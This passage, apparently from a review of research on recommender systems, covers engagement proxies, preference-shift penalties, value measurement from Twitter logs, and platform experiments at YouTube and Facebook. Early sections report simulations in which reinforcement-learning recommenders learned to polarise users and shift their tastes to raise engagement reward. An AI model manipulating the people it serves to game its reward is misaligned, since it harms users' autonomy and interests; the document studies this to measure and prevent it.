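In that simulation, the user's taste changed with what she watched, and the software was scored on how well it matched her taste as it changed. A recommender can therefore raise its score either by finding items that suit the user's taste or by shifting that taste towards the items it recommends.

A *myopic* recommender chooses whatever it predicts will get the best immediate reaction. Some platforms also use reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise total reward over a series of steps. If the reward is engagement, and some tastes produce more engagement than others, the software can increase its reward by shifting users towards those tastes, even if no engineer intends it.

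Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. In their causal model, a recommendation affects a user's hidden opinions, her opinions affect her later clicks, and her clicks produce the reward. They compare the real system with a hypothetical one trained in the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect opinions. The real system exploits user tampering if it would ever recommend something different from the hypothetical one.

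In their simulation, the software recommends 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Each right-wing article she is shown makes her more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a ceiling of 75%. Thirty left-wing articles at the original rate would get 12 clicks on average. Suppose that eight right-wing articles (an invented figure) were enough to bring her to the ceiling. Those eight would get an average of 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 articles, all left-wing, would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

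The software learned a strategy of this kind. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles for the next quarter, despite their low click rate, and mostly left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and did not use the strategy on the centrist because it had no way to polarise him. The same pattern appeared with four users whose profiles were not in the training data.

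A much cruder program earned similar rewards by recommending ten articles at random and then keeping to the source with the best record. Manipulation could therefore have been avoided with little loss of reward, but repeated training still converged on the manipulative strategy. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their simulated users, basing it loosely on research into exposure to opposing views, so the simulation is evidence about what software will do if such an effect exists. They acknowledge that it offers much less insight into how tampering would look on a real platform.

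One possible remedy is to reward the software according to a fixed model of the user's original tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that if Ruth became interested in politics on her own, such a system would keep withholding political articles. They suggest instead that only the parts of a system that represent other stakeholders, such as creators, could plan ahead, while the part that represents the user would not.

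### Penalising preference shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried a more flexible remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They aimed to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would shift users' preferences, and to penalise shifts that look suspicious.

Since nobody knows which preference shifts are good, they started from two cases they considered fairly safe. In one, preferences don't change at all. In the other, they change "naturally", as they would without the recommender's influence, which was approximated with a feed of random items. They then trained a recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how engaging its items are under the user's current, original and natural preferences. A system that shifts Ruth's preferences towards shouting drivers does well on the first score but badly on the other two.

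They tested this on simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle and drift towards whatever seems easiest to satisfy. The users choose more predictably in some regions of the circle, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose preferences lie there. The table gives total engagement for three systems, averaged over 1,000 runs.

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by original preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
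|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term planning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised planner earned the most engagement by moving users into one region of the circle, where they consumed items they would originally have found worthless. The myopic system caused a smaller shift of the same kind. The penalised planner did best on original and natural preferences, as expected, since it was trained on them. The more informative result is that it earned about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised planner and 8% less than the myopic system.

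Real platforms cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from what users had been offered and what they chose. They then used this model to train recommenders without further contact with the simulated users. The penalised planner still scored 15.52 on the sum of the three quantities, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised planner trained the same way. But the researchers designed the setting so that manipulation would be rewarded, and real people may change in more complicated ways. A random feed is also an odd way to represent how someone's preferences would develop naturally, and the penalty would discourage a recommender from introducing Ruth to opera as well as from making her angry. Carroll and colleagues noted that no one had yet measured the extent of harmful preference shift on real platforms.

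### Which preferences should count

Every penalty of this kind favours some version of the user over another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first conspiracy video is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later one is worth +100. After three videos the total is +100, so a system that maximises the total of Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it will convert him. The original Bob would never want such videos, even if he were to become a believer, whereas the converted Bob would always want them, even if he were to lose his belief.

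Most readers will side with the original Bob. But if the same numbers described a man who hates his first session of exercise and loves every later one, many people would side with the later self. We therefore cannot tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate, much as we could not tell from behaviour alone what Ruth values.

The 2024 paper compares eight answers and finds a fault in each:

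| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at each moment | The system converts Bob if it has time to profit |
| The user at the end | The system converts Bob even if it has only one step |
| The user at the start | A Bob who begins as a believer stays one, even if he would have changed his mind |
| The user as he would have developed without the system | The system cannot help him improve on that path, and may still influence him badly |
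| The user at each moment, with all influence forbidden | Often the system may do nothing |
| The user right now, with no planning ahead | Clickbait wins, because its later cost in trust does not count |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | Often the system may do nothing |

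Serving a user's original wishes can also make them miserable later. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that kept following his original wishes would push him to become a poet and to remain one.

Shortening the period over which a system plans is also an imperfect solution. It removes manipulation that takes many steps or is rewarded only later, but it leaves long-term harms out of the system's planning. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept very cautious systems or make contestable judgements about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

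### Users who train the system

Users can also influence the recommender. Ruth may skip a clip she would have enjoyed because she knows that lingering on it would bring more like it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. As in the two-system model, Ruth's reflective side decides whether to start watching and her impulsive side decides how long she stays. The platform maximises viewing time and learns from whether she starts.

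Suppose a tempting clip is worth 4 to Ruth and a repair video is worth 5, but the clip holds her for twice as long. If she skips the clip, she gives up 4 now and gains 1 on each later item. If users who prefer the clips dominate the platform's expectations, skipping is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead:

**horizon > value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)**

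Here the horizon is 5/(5 − 4), or five items. If the clip is worth only 1, the horizon falls to 1.25 items, and if it is worth 4.9, it rises to 50. Resisting is therefore hardest to justify when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative, which is also when Ruth loses least by giving in. If she does not look far enough ahead, she watches every clip and the platform learns to send more.

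A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a nuisance. If the nuisance to Ruth is 0.5, the horizon falls from five items to 3.5 under Shirali's formula, because she can signal her dislike without giving up the clips entirely. The button works because people who really want the clips have no reason to put up with the nuisance of pressing it. These results come from a model that generously assumes that Ruth knows exactly what each item is worth to her and that the platform has already worked out how users behave.

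Users can also act together. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. Activists have organised campaigns to do this on behalf of authors they believe a platform suppresses.

In this model, a protest campaign by majority users can improve recommendations for a minority. A recommender with limited data summarises all its users' tastes with a small number of patterns. It may discard a minority's pattern as noise and recommend whatever is popular to that minority instead. If enough majority users engage with a niche item that the minority likes, the minority's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. If they engage too much, the recommender will misclassify them as members of the minority, and their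 own recommendations will get worse. The platform may also benefit, because the protest produces extra engagement.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea by adding simulated activity to real reading records from the book site Goodreads. In the simulation, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the thirty most popular books promoted ten niche books and their authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. However, few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream readers. A similar model could describe coordinated bots or mass negative reviews, where the aim is to distort other people's feeds.

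### Creators who supply what ranking rewards

The formula S = V + E treats the supply of posts as fixed, but creators adapt to what succeeds. Suppose an hour of research adds 1 to a post's value, and an hour spent making it more provocative adds 2 to its error. A creator who wants an audience will choose provocation. If every creator does the same, all scores rise by 2 and the order of the posts stays the same, so nobody gains an audience and readers lose the research. If engineers measured the correlation between score and value beforehand, they measured it on posts that people no longer write. Manheim and Garrabrant call Goodhart effects "adversarial" when they arise because others exploit a measure, although a creator may just be copying whatever did well last week.

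This example is only arithmetic, but in the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that real feeds work similarly. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of information gradually changes for everyone. He suggests this could happen even if ranked feeds have little short-term effect on what individual viewers believe. An experiment that gives some users a different feed for a few months would largely miss this change, because both groups see posts by creators who are still writing for the ranking everyone else uses.

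## Statistical studies that estimate value from platform logs

X's staff decide by hand how much a reply should count compared with a like. Several statistical studies instead try to estimate from the logs how strongly each action suggests that the user valued the item. They borrow from measurement theory, which social scientists use for things that nobody can observe directly, such as quality of life or political ideology. A researcher who wants to measure socio-economic status, for example, records income and wealth and states how she thinks each relates to status.

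Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this approach at Twitter, where Milli was an intern, Belli an employee and Hardt a paid consultant. They give each item a hidden variable, V, which equals 1 if the user valued it and 0 if she did not. They aim to estimate P(V = 1 | behaviours), the probability that she valued the item given everything she did with it. A platform could then rank items by this probability instead of by a weighted sum of actions.

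### Counting with an anchor

The logs don't record whether a user values an item (V), and researchers can't infer this from behaviour without some assumption about how the two are related. Milli and colleagues' main assumption is about a single action, which they call the *anchor*. The anchor should be strong, explicit feedback whose meaning the designer is willing to vouch for, such as a report or a downvote. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value.

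Suppose people press the button on 10% of the items they don't value and never on items they do. If 1,000 clicked items receive 35 presses, about 350 of them must have been unvalued, since 10% of 350 is 35. The other 650 were valued, so a clicked item has a 65% chance of being valued. This assumes that people who don't value an item are equally likely to press the button whether or not they clicked the item.

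The general method repeats this calculation for every combination of actions. Each time, it solves two equations:

**items with a press = p₀ × unvalued items + p₁ × valued items**

**items without a press = (1 − p₀) × unvalued items + (1 − p₁) × valued items**

Here p₀ is the probability that a user presses the button on an unvalued item, and p₁ is the probability for a valued item. In the example, 35 = 0.1 × 350 + 0 × 650, and 965 = 0.9 × 350 + 1 × 650. Statisticians call this step matrix adjustment because they write the four probabilities as a matrix and invert it to find the two unknown counts.

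The 10% depends on an assumption. The logs might show that people press the button on 5% of all items, but not how many items were unvalued. Milli and colleagues assumed that half were, which gives 5 presses per 50 unvalued items, or 10%. If they had assumed that only 30% were unvalued, the rate would have been 5 in 30. The same 35 presses would then imply 210 unvalued items, and the estimate for a click would rise from 65% to 79%. The researchers argue that the assumed share matters little because it only rescales the results. Changing it does leave the order of the actions the same in this example, but because the estimates themselves change, 65% can't be read as the share of clicked items that people really value.

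Actions affect one another too, because a user may have to click on a tweet before she can reply to it. The researchers therefore draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the probability of the second. The anchor has to meet three conditions:

1. *It responds to value.* Whatever else the user did, her chance of pressing the button must depend on whether she valued the item. Otherwise p₀ equals p₁ and the two equations have no unique solution.
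2. *It affects no other recorded action.* This is plausible for a button that people usually press last.
3. *A press means the same thing whatever led up to it.* If Ruth presses the button after reading a tweet, her press must be no stronger or weaker as evidence than one from somebody who saw only the notification.

### The Twitter notification study

The researchers fitted their model to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's software had selected, such as one telling a user that several people had just liked someone's tweet. A user could open a notification from her phone's home screen or click on it in the app's notifications tab, which was the only place that offered "See less often".

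They compared three networks. The "naive" one assumed that a user's actions are independent of one another, given whether she valued the tweet. The second added arrows wherever one action requires another, as when a user must click on or open a notification before replying. The full network also had arrows from clicking and opening to the feedback button. For each action, the table gives the estimated probability that a user who took it valued the tweet.

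| Action | Naive network | No arrows to the button from click and open | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt out of notifications | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Click | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Open from home screen | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Watch video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Favourite | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

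With the 10% press rate from the earlier example, 219 presses per 1,000 clicked items would imply 2,190 unvalued items out of 1,000, and so a probability of −1.19 that a clicked item is valued. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the naive network's assumptions must be false. A user has to be in the notifications tab both to click and to press the button, so clicks and presses occur together far more often than that network allows.

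The second network's estimates were mostly valid probabilities, but strange ones. It gave a clicked tweet a 0.316 probability of being valued, below the starting probability of 0.5, so a click counted as a sign that the user did *not* value the tweet. The researchers then found that people were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening, probably because they needed to see the tweet before judging it. Suppose that 1,000 clicked tweets receive 70 presses. If we assume that people press the button on 10% of unvalued tweets, 700 of the clicked tweets were unvalued and the estimated probability of value after a click is 30%. If the press rate for unvalued tweets they have clicked on is actually 20%, only 350 were unvalued and the estimate is 65%. The extra arrows in the full network allow for this difference, and every action except opting out then raises the probability of value.

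The full network also captures effects of combined behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. If a user opened a notification from her home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability that she valued the tweet was 0.906. If she instead clicked on it in the tab before spending a long time in the app, the probability was only 0.641, presumably because she was already using the app and might have stayed anyway.

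This repair makes pressing the button depend on clicking, so the model also needs the click rates for valued and unvalued tweets, which cannot be estimated from button presses. To estimate them, Milli and colleagues compared notifications sent at random with notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm. They also assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. Suppose people click on 70 of every 1,000 random notifications and 100 of every 1,000 chosen ones. The click rate for unvalued tweets is then 7%, so the 500 unvalued tweets among the chosen ones account for 35 clicks. The other 65 clicks were on the 500 valued tweets, a rate of 13%.

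That gives an estimate of 65% for a click, and the calculation doesn't use the button. If users had valued 20% of the random notifications, the same click counts would give 75%. The researchers call this step a heuristic for a rough estimate. They warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value.

The choice of anchor is a larger value judgement, because it mostly determines what "value" means. With this anchor, people are counted as valuing whatever they would not ask to see less of. Milli and colleagues point out that people may reply to a tweet because they are angry, yet their model gives a 93% chance that someone who replies valued the tweet. If angry people argue instead of asking to see less, the model has little evidence that they disliked what they read. It also treats lingering for more than 20 seconds as stronger evidence than a favourite,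 although people linger over quarrels too.

### How to test a measure of value

If value differs from engagement, a rise in clicks cannot show that a measure of value works. Milli and colleagues drew on the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a leading handbook on judging tests, which lists five kinds of evidence for validity.

| Kind of evidence | What it would involve on Twitter |
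|---|---|
| Content | Asking whether the recorded actions are rich enough to capture value, as clicks alone would not be |
| Cognitive processes | Finding out why people take an action, since some favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation |
| Internal structure | Checking that the estimates fit expectations, for example that a favourite is stronger evidence than a click |
| Relations with other variables | Comparing the estimates with survey answers, and checking that they do not depend on the author's sex or race |
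| Consequences | Ranking by the measure and seeing whether more people complain or leave |

The notification study tested only internal structure. This is weak support because the researchers changed the network after it gave results they considered unreasonable. The final version's agreement with their expectations was therefore partly built in. A formula that only gave more weight to rarer actions might also pass the test.

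A survey measure from Meta has been through more of these tests. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected 63,708 answers to a question about how likely users were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They asked eight people to think aloud while answering, to gather evidence about cognitive processes. To examine relations with other variables, they compared users' average answers within each type of content with answers to two other surveys. The correlation was 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the user's time and 0.58 with answers about whether it matched the user's interests, so the three questions overlap but are not interchangeable.

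The answers were also better than engagement or the other surveys at predicting whether users would return the next day. In a 14-day experiment, the researchers used predicted answers to adjust the ranking, and retention, engagement and content quality all improved.

Most of these results support using the question to measure whether people will come back, and the question is worded as if coming back is what matters. If a video shows Ruth how to fix her brakes, she may have no reason to return for another like it. If she then honestly answered "unlikely", her answer would count against a video that did what she wanted.

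### Using value to set the weights

Estimates of value can also help a platform choose the weights in an ordinary ranking formula. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, consider how "value-faithful" each action is, meaning how much more likely people are to take it on a better item than on a worse one. They also consider how noisy the platform's predictions of the action are. In their model, the best weights for users are proportional to:

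**value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction**

Suppose a "like" has a value-faithfulness of 0.8 and a variance of 4, while a "wow" has a value-faithfulness of 0.5 and a variance of 1. The formula gives a weight of 0.2 to the like and 0.5 to the wow. The wow gets more weight, even though it is less faithful, because the platform can predict it more accurately.

The researchers tested this on links shared on Facebook in 2017. They used the "love" reaction as a simplified anchor and defined the value of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". They estimated weights from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links, without changing anyone's feed. By their definition, these weights delivered more value than either weights estimated without accounting for the noise or the weights Facebook used at the time, under which every emoji reaction counted five times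 as much as a like.

The comparison with Facebook's weights is partly circular, because the study used the same definition of value to set the new weights and to judge the result. Its better evidence doesn't depend on that definition. The top-ranked links contained less misinformation, according to fact-checkers, and came from websites that experts rated more highly. But a definition based on "love" may undervalue a report about a flood or a corrupt official, because readers can be glad to have seen such a report without loving it. The researchers call their definition illustrative and suggest that a platform could use surveys instead.

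Their model also includes creators who compete to provoke particular reactions. Their efforts cancel out and are wasted, as in the earlier example of creators who all turn to provocation. Actions that are hard to manipulate therefore deserve more weight for creators' sake, though not for users' sake. This result assumes that the creators' effort doesn't change the quality of the items.

### Whether and when users return

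A platform can also judge a session by whether it brings the user back. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on the model of an impulsive and a reflective self, but assumes that a user's experience makes her visit more or less often, rather than stop all at once. In its model, a moreish session makes her likely to reopen the app soon, but this effect fades quickly, while the effect of a useful session lasts longer.

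They describe her visits with a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events, as an earthquake does with aftershocks:

**visit rate = base rate + Σ (α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t))**

The sum runs over her past sessions, and *t* is the time since each one. A session directly triggers an average of α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through usefulness. The two β values determine how quickly each effect fades, and β₁ is larger than β₂.

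The table shows how much each of two invented sessions adds to Ruth's visit rate, in visits per day. It uses β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in the researchers' simulations, with time measured in days.

| Time since the session | Moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Useful session (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.70 | 0.80 |
| Half a day | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| One day | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Two days | 0.01 | 0.05 |

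Each session directly triggers half an extra visit on average, so the sessions can be distinguished by the timing of return visits but not by their number. The software compares when Ruth returns with what she saw in each session, estimates separately what she finds moreish and what she finds useful, and ranks items by their estimated usefulness to her.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that both sets of a user's tastes can be recovered from enough data if three conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different rates, the sessions must be varied enough to reveal her reactions to different kinds of content, and what the platform shows her must not depend on when she visited before. The last condition is hard to meet with an ordinary recommender, because such systems change the feed in response to her earlier visits.

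The method was tested only on simulated users who behaved as the model assumes. Ranking by estimated usefulness reached the highest benefit possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement reached about half of that, even when the user's tastes for moreish and useful content conflicted only slightly. When the two effects faded at the same rate, the estimates of the user's tastes were very poor.

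The method also needs a lot of data. The test of different fading rates used about a million sessions from one simulated user. At ten visits a day, Ruth would take 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a platform could pool data from people who behave very similarly.

The method can mathematically separate an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly, but treating the slow one as good for the user is a value judgement, and a lasting compulsion would be a counterexample. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction, in which users may keep returning regardless of their experience of the platform. But they cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention tend to go together, so they expect the method to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right.

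Anwar and colleagues use ratings instead of timing to separate enrichment from temptation. Suppose that Ruth gives enrichment a weight of one quarter when she chooses an item and three quarters when she rates it. Temptation gets the rest of the weight each time. If the clip of shouting drivers has a choice score of 6.25 and a rating score of 2.75, its enrichment must be 1 and its temptation 8. In practice, the software has to estimate the weights as well as the scores. The value judgement is to trust ratings over choices. If Ruth gives high ratings to whatever she thinks a sensible person would watch, the software will score those items as enriching even when they aren't.

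Other recent studies treat return visits as a goal in themselves. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) used Pinterest users' later revisits as a training signal and reports better long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. The paper justifies retention as a goal on openly commercial grounds, citing its effect on growth and revenue.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked for actions that were early signs of occasional users becoming regular ones. It counted users as occasional if they were active on at most one day in each of two weeks, and as regular if they were later active on at least three days in each of two weeks. Only about 4% of the occasional users became regular.

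The associations between several shallow forms of engagement and later activity changed sign once the analysis controlled for how many items people had seen. Someone who sees twice as many posts has twice as many chances to like one, so a raw count of likes partly measures how long she scrolled. Saves and deep engagement with varied content were still associated with more later activity. But these are correlations, and someone who has just taken up cycling might save more repair guides and open the app more often even if the guides don't affect how often she visits.

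## Platforms' own experiments and internal records

To find out whether repair guides bring people back, a platform can show more of these guides to a randomly chosen group of users. Large platforms run such experiments all the time but publish few. Outsiders learn about the rest from company announcements, leaked documents, court testimony and what staff are willing to tell researchers.

### Switching off engagement ranking

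The simplest experiment gives people a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) tested, with Meta, such feeds on consenting Facebook and Instagram users for three months around the 2020 US election. Time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. In a 2018 test, Facebook had found a drop of only 3% after ten days, but time spent was still falling when the test ended. Twitter moved a group of users to a chronological feed in 2016 and kept them there. Years later, they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users.

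On their own, these figures show only that ranking keeps people scrolling, which they may do without valuing what they see. Retention is better evidence of value because users have to decide to open the app. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms have kept some users on chronological feeds for long periods, and that these users also came back substantially less, with effects lasting months or years.

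That claim comes from their 2024 workshop. Eighteen people from seven platforms, three universities and one institute, along with former staff of an eighth platform, spent eight hours revising 20 propositions that the organisers had drafted. Participants could draw on unpublished experiments, but readers cannot check what "multiple platforms reported", because the report rarely names the platforms. Several of its authors worked for LinkedIn or Pinterest. Much of its public evidence comes from leaked Facebook documents, so the evidence is strongest for Facebook.

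The chronological tests also compare two whole systems. The ranked feeds used many factors besides predicted engagement, including penalties for low-quality posts, and the chronological feeds usually kept a few filters. These differences may explain why the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was 70% higher on Facebook's chronological feed than on its ranked one, and 20% higher on Instagram's. But uncivil posts were less common on Facebook's chronological feed.

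Bandy and Lazovich (2023), in *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, studied abusive posts that break no rule, such as some insults. These made up a slightly smaller share of ranked feeds than of chronological ones, but people with ranked feeds saw more of them in total because they saw more posts. Cunningham and colleagues put the share about 8% higher in the chronological group. People with chronological feeds saw 62 posts for every 100 that people with ranked feeds saw, so they saw about a third fewer abusive posts (0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67).

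Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge or in affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. But the experiment changed only the participants' feeds, so it could not measure how changing everyone's feed might affect what politicians and creators post.

### Personalised shops

Online shops offer clearer evidence that personalisation can help people, because they record what happens after a purchase, including whether customers return products they dislike.

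*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports an experiment run from January 2020 to December 2021 on 9 million customers of the furniture retailer Wayfair, where Zuber works. One group saw product lists tailored to their browsing, and the other saw bestsellers. Customers with personalised lists were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Products from smaller and more specialised sellers were also 15% more likely to appear at the top. Compulsive buying alone seems unlikely to explain the lower return rate.

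In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov analysed a similar randomised experiment at a large online retailer. Customers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more than those who saw bestsellers. The researchers then used a model of how people search to infer what the retailer's software was optimising for. The software gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to customers and what they pay. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) note in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven.

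The estimate of consumer surplus assumes that people's choices reveal what they value, which is a safer assumption for buying a sofa than for watching videos late at night. Neither experiment shows whether sellers would raise their prices once the software sent them their keenest customers, because both groups bought from the same sellers.

### YouTube: from clicks to satisfaction

YouTube once recommended videos according to how many clicks they received. YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) compared this to suggesting a television show because many people had flipped past it. Creators known as the "Reply Girls" exploited the system by posting irrelevant videos that attracted clicks. In a WNYC Studios interview about them, YouTube's Cristos Goodrow compared the old method to a salesperson telling you which camera most people buy. He argued that using watch time was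 more like asking customers afterwards how much they liked the camera. That comparison overstates what watch time shows, because people may keep watching a video they don't particularly like.

In March 2012, YouTube made watch time the leading signal, ahead of clicks. Views immediately fell by 20%, Goodrow recalled in *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post for YouTube. Cunningham and colleagues cite him as the source for a long-term increase in retention, but the post gives no retention figures and describes no comparison group.

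Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had rebuilt its business around watch time and used such metrics in decisions beyond recommendations, including staff pay and software design. By then, critics were calling the service addictive and socially corrosive. YouTube was developing a replacement metric called "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work.

Goodrow concedes that not all watch time is equally valuable, and says he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. It trains software on these answers to predict how everyone else would rate videos, and holds back some answers to test the predictions.

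YouTube does not want to recommend some videos even if viewers enjoy them, such as those claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators judge whether videos are authoritative or "borderline", meaning close to breaking the rules, and software extends their judgements to the rest of the site. YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019. In the United States, the time people spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to then fell by 70%. Demotion reduced viewing, but that figure does not measure whether viewers were better off. The policy also suited the company commercially, because many advertisers avoid these videos.

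An earlier change is better evidence about what viewers want. In 2015 YouTube began to demote "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. In remarks published in a 2017 book, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Goodrow said watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above that of a holdback group after three months. In his 2021 post, he mentions only a 0.5% increase over two and a half months. Both accounts could be right if watch time went from 0.5% below the comparison group to 0.5% above it, but neither includes the underlying data.

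### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook changed its proxy after a decline it could not fully explain. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017 and that people were writing fewer original posts. Staff suspected that video and other professional content was part of the cause.

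In December 2017, according to KEYT, Facebook quickly devised a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg announced the change in January 2018, citing research that passive viewing was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. He predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook. In internal memos and training videos, staff said the change was also meant to revive engagement before people left.

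Facebook assigned points to each interaction that a post produced:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then adjusted the points with multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. A reaction, even an angry face, earned five points and a like earned one, the same ratio Facebook had used since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

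In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were spreading best. One post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the shares and comments had counted as significant, they would have earned 870,000 points before the multipliers, the same as 870,000 likes.

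The points reflected how much effort people put into a response, but not whether it was friendly. Participants in the 2024 workshop said that high-effort actions, such as long comments, tend to matter most for retention. A company could therefore have a good commercial reason to choose weights that also favour arguments.

Facebook's researchers warned that political parties were adapting to the new algorithm. In April 2019, two of them described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that it had raised its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%, explicitly because of the algorithm. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tactics, and BuzzFeed had a commercial reason to complain, since its traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018. But the researchers heard similar complaints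 from Taiwan and India, and Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

### What MSI did for users

MSI mostly worked as a business measure. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

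The evidence that users benefited overall is much weaker. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes MSI as an explicit proxy for well-being for which Facebook had published no outcomes. Leaked documents later showed that, in a 2018 holdback test, MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. If 200 people in every thousand gave the top answer without MSI, 201 would give it with MSI. Other large tests found effects on satisfaction and relevance that were barely significant or not significant.

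Facebook also surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a six-month holdback group. If the sample was split evenly between the groups, the survey would probably have detected an average difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is 0.04 of a point on a ten-point scale with a standard deviation of two points. MSI therefore probably did very little for the well-being of the average user, at least over six months, although an average can hide larger effects on a few people.

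Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in summer 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. This could be consistent with the small rise in satisfaction in the holdback test. People may have been reacting to other changes that year, which would have affected both groups in the test. MSI may also have made both groups' feeds worse by changing what parties and publishers posted.

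### Correcting the metric

By 2020, staff had identified a troublesome part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which promoted a post if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this term for civic and health posts helped curb false content, and Facebook made the change that spring.

Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on such problems, proposed extending it. She wrote that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI had become a criterion for launching changes, so engineers could correct MSI only in ways that did not lower it by much.

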